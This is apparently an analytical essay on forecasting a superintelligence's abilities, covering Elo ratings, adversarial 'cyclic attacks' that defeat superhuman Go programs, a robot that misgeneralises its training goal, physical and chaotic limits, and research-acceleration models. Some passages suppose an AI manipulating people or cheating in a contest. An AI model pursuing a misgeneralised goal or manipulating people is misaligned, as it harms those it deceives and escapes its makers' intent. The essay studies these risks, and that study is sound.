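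where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The best chess programs are rated about 800 points above the best human players, though this is only an estimate because programs mostly get their ratings by playing one another. A player with that lead might win 98 games out of 100 and draw the other two.

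Deep Blue didn't have such a lead. It lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996 and beat him by 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Under the formula, the 1997 score corresponds to a lead of less than 60 points, and six games are too few to measure even that. Everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win and that chess is a game of skill, but nobody could confidently predict the result. Deep Blue is therefore an odd example of a result being easier to predict than the moves, unless the opponent is an ordinary player.

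The same was true of Go in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee expected to win 5 to 0 or 4 to 1, but he lost 4 to 1. He knew AlphaGo's goal, but not how good it had become.

A forecaster who says that a superintelligence would beat people in some contest has to estimate how large its lead would be, and most contests have no ratings to look up. The phrase "greatly exceeds" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence may mean an expected score of 0.76 in one contest and 0.99 in another.

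### Playing without a queen

Elo ratings are based on games in which both players start with the same pieces. Handicap games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer, show how far skill can make up for the disadvantage.

In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess program Komodo by 5 to 1 when Komodo started every game without a knight. Komodo's large lead in skill was not enough to make up for the missing piece. Newer programs have done better. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses the same method as DeepMind's AlphaZero, and its developers have made versions for playing without a knight, a rook or the queen. The version without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games, and the one without a queen has beaten many amateurs.

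These versions had to play differently from a normal chess program, which assumes its opponent will find the best reply. A normal program that starts without a queen evaluates every move as losing, so it has little reason to choose a tricky move over a simple one. A program that expects human mistakes can keep the position complicated and wait for its opponent to make one.

So how much material a stronger player can give up and still win depends on how good the opponent is and how long the opponent has to think. Against a player as good as itself, Leela without a queen would lose almost every time. A player with only a king can't win at all, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

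This matters for claims about a superintelligence that starts with very little, such as the $1,000 in the stock-market example. Such claims may be true if its opponents are careless and in a hurry, but false if they are careful and have plenty of time.

### Surprises and hidden weaknesses in Go

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee. The move completely surprised both Lee and the commentators, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) recount in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, as Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect when a stronger player makes a surprising move.

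One move isn't much evidence, and people remember this one partly because AlphaGo won. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated very unlikely, and AlphaGo then made several poor moves and lost. AlphaGo was the better player, but it had a weakness that its record hadn't revealed, and Lee found it during the game.

Researchers later searched for such weaknesses deliberately. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They didn't play Go well, but won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders.

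In the best-known trick, called a cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. The attack also worked on superhuman Go programs other than KataGo, even though the adversary had never trained against them.

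By the Elo formula, a 97% score would put the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, but it isn't that much better at Go. A single rating predicts results reliably only if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones, and an adversary that relies on one trick doesn't fit that pattern. KataGo's high rating was therefore a good guide to its results against ordinary players, but not against an opponent that had trained to beat it.

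Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the problem:

- training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the attack
- repeatedly training new adversaries and then training the program against them
- changing the design of the program's neural network.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained adversaries. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go as a favourable case because Go programs are extremely strong and already train against opponents.

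People might be able to beat a superintelligence by finding its equivalent of the cyclic attack, but KataGo was unusually easy to study. The adversaries could play it repeatedly, and it didn't learn from its defeats between games. A superintelligence might not give its opponents a second attempt. They would have a better chance if they could practise on a weaker system with the same flaw, as the attack's success against other Go programs suggests.

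People may have exploitable weaknesses too, since nothing in these results is specific to computers. A superintelligence that can study people closely might find tricks that work on us as reliably as the cyclic attack worked on KataGo.

### When nobody knows the goal

Go's rules determine what counts as winning, so anyone can tell what a Go program is for. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can take the goals of a future AI system for granted in this way, and that people who say "we only need to know its goal" are assuming what they need to show. They consider three things a goal might be:

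- It might be a summary of what the system tends to do. Then knowing the goal requires predicting the behaviour first.
- It might be something the system picked up in training. Then the trainers may be wrong about what it picked up.
- It might be something engineers wrote directly into the system. That would solve the problem, but the most promising AI systems don't have goals of this kind.

For training, they imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. It becomes good at this, so its makers believe it wants to find the square. When they let it out, it gets hold of some red paint and starts painting the ground. It had learned to like red ground, and in the labyrinth the only way to get any was to find the square.

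The objection to treating a goal as a summary of behaviour is too strong. People who watched Kasparov play learned that he wanted to win, and they could use that to predict the results of games he hadn't played yet. Arbital suggests a similar approach for AI. If a short description fits the results of everything an agent has done so far, we can treat it as a possible goal and expect the agent's future results to fit it too.

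But the robot example shows when this fails. In the labyrinth, the robot would behave the same way whether it wanted to find the square or wanted red ground, so its makers could watch it for years without learning which it wanted. They would find out only when it had a new option, and a superintelligence would have a great many new options.

We can make some predictions about an agent even without knowing its goals, because different goals often need the same means. We might therefore be surer of how it works than of what it wants. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine. We might have no idea what it was for, but if it had superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electrical energy efficiently and that its makers were very good engineers.

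Bostrom went further in a comment on Vinge's work that Yampolskiy quotes. He thought a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested working out which sets of values its builders are likely to have, and predicting a world arranged to suit one of them. This second prediction assumes that the builders can give the machine the values they want, which the makers of the robot mistakenly thought they had done.

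We can't predict whether the machine would use an ability, whom it would use it on, or what damage it would accept unless we know its goal. If a locksmith is the best in the country, you can predict that she could open your front door, but not whether she will come to your house tonight or whether she would be there to help you.

Like the claim about the door, a claim about what a superintelligence could do is about what would happen if the machine tried. People can therefore judge many such claims without knowing the machine's goals, but they need to know those goals before concluding that it will do what it could.

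### Understanding afterwards

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison between people facing a superintelligence and dogs facing people. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a person can in principle understand any explanation that any mind can. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but he argues that people can make up the difference with time, paper and computers. Dogs can't catch up with people this way because they don't create explanations.

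If Deutsch is right, people could eventually understand anything a superintelligence did. That wouldn't help much with forecasting, though, because people can understand something once they have seen it without having been able to think of it beforehand. The 11th-century person couldn't have predicted the air conditioner, even though a patient teacher could have taught him how it works.

Being able to understand something in principle also isn't enough if it takes too long. A chess player who needs ten years to understand why a move was strong has still lost the game. This is consistent with Deutsch's view, since he argues in the same book that nobody can predict the content of knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

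Schut and colleagues tested a modest form of the claim in chess. They wanted to know whether grandmasters could learn something new from AlphaZero, which had learned only from games against itself.

The researchers first looked for positions where AlphaZero had learned something late in its training. They compared two versions, 75 Elo points apart, and kept the positions in which the versions disagreed about the best move. (They give the better version an expected score of 0.68 against the weaker one, but the standard formula gives 0.61.) In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a pattern of activity in its neural network that was stronger, or in some cases weaker, in the chosen line. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.

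Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both of Schut and colleagues' tests. They first checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom found the right moves for a concept, could learn them from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these fitted the human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

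Finally, they gave four of the world's top grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new ones. All four improved. In one example position, most players would capture with a rook on one side of the board, while AlphaZero retreats its queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side. Many of the concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that go against what chess players normally learn.

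This supports Deutsch a little, because some of the best players alive could learn knowledge that was new to them. But there were only four of them, and the researchers had deliberately kept only concepts that another player could learn from examples. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb without that selection.

Grandmasters could understand AlphaZero's moves after it played them, but they couldn't anticipate them. Even after learning from those moves they would still lose to it, because knowing a few of a stronger player's ideas isn't enough to predict the rest.

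### Why games may mislead

Chess and Go provide most of the evidence that people can predict results without predicting actions, and they suit such predictions unusually well. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, luck plays almost no part, and everybody agrees on who won. A program can also easily play millions of practice games. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because checking who is right is much easier in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine.

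In some ways, games make a superintelligence look weaker than it would be. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists things a player could do in a real chess game besides making good moves, such as bribing the opponent with candy, drugging him, switching the pieces while he isn't looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Players also take turns, so someone who thinks a million times faster can't make a million moves while the opponent makes one.

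In other ways, games make a superintelligence look stronger than it would be in the world. There, it may lack equipment it needs, or information that no amount of thinking can replace. Tiny disturbances may also ruin its forecasts, as they do with the weather. We also can't infer from an 800-point lead in chess how large its lead would be in politics or war, where there have been too few contests to measure it.

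Real plans often need several successes in a row, so they can fail even when each step is very likely to succeed. If a plan requires winning 70 separate contests and the machine has a 99% chance of winning each, it has only about an even chance of winning all of them. The machine could improve its odds by choosing a plan with fewer steps or by preparing alternatives in case a step fails.

Everyone knows the goal of the AI trying to turn $1,000 into $1 trillion. Its results depend partly on skill, but prices also react to news that nobody has yet. Its lead over other traders and its weaknesses are unknown. The other traders and the broker can also stop dealing with it, whereas Kasparov couldn't stop playing Deep Blue without losing the match.

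## Finding what no intelligence could do

To show that a superintelligence couldn't do something, we need to find an obstacle that would stop any mind, however able. We saw one with the stock-market claim, because even a perfect trader can't win money that nobody will risk.

Heninger and Johnson look for limits on what any intelligence could do by imagining a mind with unlimited memory and thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. If that mind would fail at a task, so would every weaker one, including any that an intelligence explosion could produce.

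### Physical law and energy

The limits from physics are the firmest because they are numerical. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 will buy more than 10<sup>57</sup> calculations per second in 2099. If each calculation erases one bit, the $1,000 computer would need at least as much power as seven billion Suns produce.

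Landauer's minimum is lower for colder computers, and it doesn't apply to a computer that never erases information, which is possible in principle. So the calculation rules out the prediction only for ordinary computers at room temperature. Someone could still defend the prediction by proposing a much colder computer, or one that erases nothing, and explaining how it would work.

The speed of light is harder to get around. A radio signal between Earth and Mars takes at least three minutes each way, so no machine on Earth can see a rover on Mars heading for a rock and stop it within five minutes. But a machine on Earth could put a second machine on Mars to drive the rover.

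### Computational difficulty

Some problems can be solved by a known method, but the method would take too long on any computer. For example, a superintelligence could not read a message encrypted with a modern 256-bit cipher by trying every key, because there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys. If each guess erases one bit at room temperature, a computer using the Sun's entire output would need about 30 billion trillion years to try them all. A quantum computer would need only about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> steps, but at a trillion steps a second, that would still take 10<sup>19</sup> years.

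This rules out one method of reading the message. The machine might instead steal the key, guess a weak password, or persuade the recipient to forward the message. It might also find a flaw in the cipher, since nobody has proved that common ciphers have no shortcut.

A problem can be much easier than you would expect from the number of possible answers. A driver with 30 deliveries could make them in more than 10<sup>32</sup> different orders, yet ordinary software can find the shortest route because it can rule out huge numbers of orders without checking each one. Before accepting that a task is too hard to compute, we should ask whether it requires a perfect answer in every possible case or only a good answer in the cases that will arise.

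### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson use this to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and the position of every object. Even if the laws of nature fix the future exactly, a mind that knows the present only approximately will soon be unable to make even rough predictions about a chaotic system.

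Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If today's weather were measured 1,000 times more accurately, the forecast would stay useful for about 20 more days, because the error takes about ten doublings to grow back.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 20 |
| 1 million times | 40 |
| 1 billion times | 60 |

Predicting another 20 days ahead requires measurements 1,000 times more precise. That is a small gain for so much extra precision, but it remains possible until quantum physics limits the measurements.

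Real weather has a tighter limit because errors grow faster in small features than in large ones. An error about a storm cloud can double in about an hour, while an error about a weather system the size of France takes days to double. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that this could put a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Better instruments remove errors in the larger features first. The remaining errors are in small features, where they grow quickly and then spread to larger ones.

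For example, suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across. In a standard theory of turbulence, each step down to features half the size takes 63% as long, so the step from 250 km to 500 km takes a little over three days. All the steps, down to the smallest, add up to 13.5 days. Instruments that captured everything down to 1 km would allow forecasts nearly that far ahead. Making them 1,000 times finer, so that they captured every gust a metre across, would add about three hours.

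Meteorologists usually put the real limit on weather forecasts at roughly two weeks. This estimate comes from theory and simulations, so it is less certain than the speed of light. Heninger and Johnson say today's simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than historical averages for the same place. If both figures are right, a superintelligence could extend today's best forecasts by only a few days.

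The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details aren't. For example, a superintelligence could predict that July in London will be warmer than January, and it might be much better than we are at predicting averages in general. But some chaotic systems can settle into several quite different patterns, or change their averages unpredictably over time, and then even the averages may be impossible to forecast.

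### Steering what you can't forecast

Heninger (2023) calculates a limit of this kind exactly in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. He simplifies the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others.

Suppose two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance of d centimetres apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces directions at least d/2 radians apart. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least d radians to each other. By the time they have travelled 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 5d centimetres apart.

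So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball predicted to hit the middle of the next disk could then miss it completely. Quantum physics prevents anyone from doing much better, since fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. No intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces.

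Heninger also concludes that chaos limits a pinball player's abilities, but his critics disagree. He acknowledges that professional players mostly catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper. They avoid the chaotic part of the table, so his limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the bounces doesn't limit the score.

Players could keep the ball in the chaotic part if the rules let them touch it. Suppose a machine can see the ball after each bounce and nudge it back to within a millimetre of its planned path. The error grows to about five millimetres by the next disk, but the ball still hits the disk, and the machine corrects it again. The machine can repeat this forever, using measurements ten million times coarser than the width of an atom. Experimental fusion reactors similarly hold a turbulent, extremely hot gas in place by constantly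 adjusting magnetic fields.

To steer something, the machine has to keep watching it, react before the error grows too large, and be strong enough to correct it. If the machine can push only once, it needs a forecast that reaches all the way to the result it wants. A machine trying to bring rain in a month with one well-chosen puff of air would run into the two-week limit. With thousands of pushes over the month, each might need only a short forecast, but the machine would need equipment all over the sky. It is often easier to prepare for whatever happens, as people do when they build a roof.

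The same distinction matters for claims about manipulating people. Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances enough to make behaviour unpredictable, but if it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to control someone precisely for a long time. I think this is only mildly reassuring, because con artists can't predict what their victims will say next either, and they manage by listening to the answer and adjusting.

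### What a falling apple can tell

A mind can also fail because it lacks the information it needs. The best-known argument about this limit is over a sentence in Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, stars begin to flicker, transmitting a series of pictures to humanity at one bit per second. Each picture takes about a month and a half to arrive, and people have ten years to study it before the next. By the third, they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

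Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He adds that it might not consider the theory the most likely hypothesis, but would take it seriously.

He accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by how likely they are), so 20 bits can pick out at most one of about a million equally likely ones. This limit doesn't rule out the claim about the apple, since the equations of relativity might fit into a kilobyte and a single image can contain much more. But he adds that a bit is useless if it has no connection with what you want to know, and the dispute is mostly about whether a webcam could pick up any connection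 between the apple's fall and relativity.

titotal, a computational physicist who analysed the sentence in 2023, argues that it hasn't. Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other. Two apples weighing 100 grams each, half a metre apart, would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds because of the other's pull, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. (titotal's figure for the movement is about ten times smaller because of a slip in the arithmetic, which doesn't affect the argument.) On video, the apples fall side by side and show no sign of attracting each other.

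The machine can explain the fall by attraction between masses only if it assumes an enormous object is out of view, about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything it can see. Simpler explanations are that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's is even harder. Astronomers did it with centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit differed from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and with photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse.

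More video wouldn't help much, because frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal reveals at the end that the analysis's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. No mind can use a picture to choose between two theories if the picture could look the same whichever is true.

Readers raised several objections:

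- **Relativity may be simple to a superintelligence.** Its equations are short for anyone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces. titotal replied that it might count as the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for a machine that has seen three pictures.
- **The picture shows more than a fall.** Shadows, colours and the bending of light in water drops say something about how light behaves, and relativity grew out of the study of light. titotal answered that a webcam records only the brightness of three colours, through filters the machine knows nothing about.
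- **Apples need chemistry.** A world that followed only Newton's laws couldn't contain real apples, so seeing one is evidence of deeper physics. But a machine that has seen only pictures can't tell whether the apple is real.

One defender decided not to defend the three frames at all, since the claim might be exaggerated and nothing important depended on it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "invent". titotal takes the sentence to mean that the machine would think relativity fairly likely. If it means only that relativity would be somewhere on the machine's list of possible theories, the claim is quite plausible, because Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry it uses in the 1850s without observing a falling apple. But then the theory comes almost entirely from mathematics, and the machine can't do much with it. An engineer who has a list of a million possible laws of physics,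 and doesn't know which is true, can't build something that works under only one of them.

titotal's spaceship is interesting here, because Einstein himself began from the thought that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence might well get that far from a video. Finding out whether it was right would take the right kind of measurement, and people had to build special equipment to make those measurements.

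A claim that a superintelligence could work something out can be tested by checking whether two possible worlds would give it the same data but have different answers. If so, the machine can't determine which world it is in from that data. It may still be able to request better data, and it may find useful clues where people see none. Astronomers detect planets around other stars from a slight, regular dimming of the starlight, which would have seemed incredible to most people a few centuries ago.

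### Data, hardware and time

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses limits like these to argue against an intelligence explosion. It starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Growth is exponential if effort rises in proportion to intelligence while resistance stays the same, but only linear if resistance rises in proportion too.

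To find out whether resistance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which nearly every plan depends on. An ideal predictor starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them as data arrive, using Bayes' rule. It could improve in four ways:

- It could do the calculation more accurately, but never better than exactly.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
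- It could start with better beliefs, but it has no way to know which are better without using data.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

A system that only rewrites its own code will therefore run out of improvements. To improve further, it needs more hardware and data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. Benthall concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can store and use data.

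He is right that thinking can't replace data, but his four limits don't show that an explosion is unlikely, because they establish where software improvement must end but not how far today's systems are from that point. AI software has recently been improving fast, so there was clearly a lot left to improve in 2015. An AI company can also buy chips and collect data, which an isolated program can't.

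Some data take a fixed time to arrive. Suppose a superintelligence says in 2045 that its new treatment will let 50-year-olds live to 150. It might be right, and it might have excellent reasons from cells and mice. But no 50-year-old treated that year can turn 150 before 2145, so direct proof has to wait until then, and any earlier confidence has to come from theory and faster tests on something else. A superintelligence could need far fewer experiments than we do, or run many at once, but neither would make any single experiment shorter.

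### Where an explosion might stop

Even a task that some possible mind could do may be too hard for the machine that an intelligence explosion actually produces. Ord lists six ceilings at which the explosion might stop, from the highest down:

1. **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, could still lose a game that started too unevenly, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
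2. **Resources.** With perfect software and hardware, a machine confined to our solar system would have one star out of the galaxy's 200 billion.
3. **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
4. **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program running on the same computer.
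5. **Training data.** Some knowledge is hard to put into words or depends on a particular situation, so the data may not contain it.
6. **The starting system.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop progress before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

A civilisation spreading through space in all directions can't expand faster than light, so the volume it reaches, and with it the supply of resources, grows at most with the cube of time. Ten times as long allows 1,000 times the volume. Exponential growth in the use of resources would soon exceed that supply.

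A system may also become so large and complicated that it is hard to improve further, and stop well short of the best possible design. (A minimum generation time is a different sort of limit, because it slows the climb without lowering the top.)

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the highest possible ceiling, and that two explosions needn't stop at the same level. Suppose one company's AI stops improving because it has no good data about biology, while another's stops because neural networks can't get any better at mathematics. Both may be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. People often assume that an explosion would continue to the highest ceiling, and then predict what the machine could do by treating it as perfectly rational or all-knowing. A forecaster who did this would overestimate the first AI's ability in biology and the second's in mathematics.

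The lower ceilings may not last. If an AI has reached the limit of silicon chips, someone may invent another kind of computer, and progress can resume. So anyone forecasting what an AI could do after an intelligence explosion should state which ceiling stopped it and whether someone might have raised that ceiling by the forecast date.

### How far above us the limits are

The usual reply to all these limits is that they may be far too high to matter. Yudkowsky observes that when people hear that something has a limit, they assume the limit is about the size they are used to. A supernova's power is limited, for example, but it is still far more than a fireproof suit could withstand.

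The evidence suggests that the room for improvement over humans varies by task. A competent child can already play tic-tac-toe as well as possible. Weather forecasts may be extendable by only a few more days. In chess, there were hundreds of Elo points of room above the world champion, but people couldn't have measured this before programs became that strong. The best programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so they may not have much room left to improve.

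Computers are still far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. A recent AI chip uses tens or hundreds of millions of times Landauer's minimum energy for each arithmetic operation, though part of that gap is unavoidable because one operation involves many bits. Human brains are also unlikely to be close to the best that physics allows, since they have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

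One reader of Heninger and Johnson imagined a machine that does the work of ten trillion clever and conscientious people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. It couldn't forecast next month's weather or guess a 256-bit key, but it could do far more than humanity can. In a contest with people, a machine needs only to be better than they are. People gain no advantage over it from limits they share, such as being unable to forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead.

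A proven limit applies only under the conditions in the proof. If you choose rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die in secret, no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than a third of the rounds. But researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every time. Its camera detects the shape a person's hand is starting to make, and within milliseconds the robot makes the shape that beats it.

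## Finding what a superintelligence could at least do

Upper limits let forecasters rule out claims about what a superintelligence could do, but preparing for one also requires a lower limit, a minimum it could achieve. To set one, forecasters start from something people can already do, something nature already does, or something known physics clearly allows, and argue that a superintelligence could do at least that. Trying to imagine what a brilliant mind would come up with won't produce a lower limit, because our imagination is limited by our own ability.

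### Expert work, faster and in many copies

If an AI system can do everything a good researcher does at a desk, its owners can run many copies of it, and perhaps run each copy faster, without making it any cleverer. Chan and colleagues use this argument to estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

Some conclusions about what a superintelligence could do carry little risk of error. Suppose someone could answer a medical question by reading 100 million papers, at an hour each. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50,000 years to read them all, while 20 million AI workers could divide the papers among themselves and finish in five hours.

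Other work is harder to divide among many workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a 1999 chess game in which many good players together failed to beat a great one. Kasparov played against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted, and Kasparov won.

Copies of one system also share its weaknesses. If a system overlooks a certain kind of error, 20 million copies voting on an answer will probably overlook it too.

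Extra speed helps even when the work can't be divided. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI researchers could be experts in many fields at once, and could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that people discovered five years ago.

All this assumes the AI can do the whole job. If it can do only 90% of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and the limit Tadepalli calculated applies no matter how many copies of the AI there are.

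### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the copies argument to set a much higher minimum. They think that once AI does as much research as people do, a century's worth of technological progress will probably follow within ten years, unless people agree to slow down.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. One estimate is that AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers would contribute as much, grows at least 25-fold a year. This figure combines two trends. The price of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold. While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does half of the research, the total grows almost as fast as the AI part.

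The claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort compares growth rates of 2,400% and 4% a year. Counting doublings gives a smaller but still enormous ratio. AI effort doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort once every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

To work out how much research a century in a decade would take, they use the same kind of equation as the one for software:

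A′/A = αS<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. For the economy as a whole they take λ to be 0.75 and β to be 2.4, so at today's 4% growth in researchers, technology improves by 1.25% a year. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Making progress ten times as fast straight away takes 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5, times as much research. (It takes more than ten times as much because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.)
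2. Good ideas then run out ten times as fast, so research effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is a factor of about 29.
3. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 620.

They compare this with two scenarios for the ten years after AI research effort matches human effort.

| Yearly growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2 times |
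| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

Even the conservative scenario provides about 16,000 times as much growth as the calculation requires. By their estimate it would bring more than 300 years of progress. (One later passage in the paper gives the low total as ten billion, but the growth rates in the table produce ten million.)

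The scenario is conservative only by recent standards, since it still assumes that algorithms become 10,000 times as efficient in ten years. That gain has to come from AI research. For technology in general, the returns to research (λ/β) are about 0.3, far below the value of 1 at which progress could keep accelerating by itself.

The result is also an average over all of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. They say the world could make a century of technological progress in a decade even if medicine made none. So even if we accept the whole argument, it sets no lower limit on what AI could do for cancer.

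### When thinking isn't the slow part

Suppose a project takes five years: four of thinking and one of waiting that nobody can shorten, such as for a crop to grow. If the thinking became instant, the project would still take a year, so no amount of intelligence could make it more than five times as fast.

In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the original time and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

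1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast.

| Everything else becomes | 5% waiting | 20% waiting | 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 times as fast | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 times as fast | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| instant | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Most of the benefit of faster thinking comes from the first increases in speed. If a project is 20% waiting and 80% thinking, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and no further increase in thinking speed can make it more than five times as fast.

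MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratories and equipment. They give thinking a weight of 70% in research and physical inputs 30%, and assume that the physical inputs don't grow. This raises the research needed from 620 times to about 10,000 times, still far below ten million. But in their formula, extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, though it takes more and more thinking as the shortage grows. If some of the waiting can't be shortened, no amount of thinking will make up for it.

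In a footnote, they consider a more pessimistic formula, crediting the point to Phil Trammell. If the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, ten million times as much research makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They accept that on this formula the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

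So the lower limit depends heavily on how far thinking can replace waiting, and we can't determine that from history. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these models only on growth rates of a few per cent a year.

The share of a project's time spent waiting depends on who runs it. Suppose a team looking for a drug runs six trials one after another, each lasting a year, and thinks for a year before each. Half of the twelve years is waiting, so instant thinking would save only six years. A team with much better judgement might pick the right drug first and need only one trial. A team with more money might run all six at once. With instant thinking, either team could finish in one year instead of twelve, but no sooner, because a trial still takes a year.

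### Amodei against Narayanan and Kapoor

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in an essay in October 2024. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker or one more field. Amodei suggested asking the same about intelligence, and called the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". Extra intelligence adds little to a task that is held back by a lack of something else.

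He listed other factors that could limit progress: the speed of the outside world, data, the unpredictability of some systems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He expected these to hold AI back at first, but thought it would later find ways around many of them. For biology and medicine, he predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That is about ten times the normal pace, so by the arithmetic above, his prediction requires AI to cut the unavoidable waiting in biology to a tenth of the time research now takes.

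Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect much less in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow process in which people and organisations learn to use those products. They expect AI's full effects to take decades, as electricity's did. They think much of the delay comes from people having to change how they work and learn from experience what is safe, so faster thinking can't remove it.

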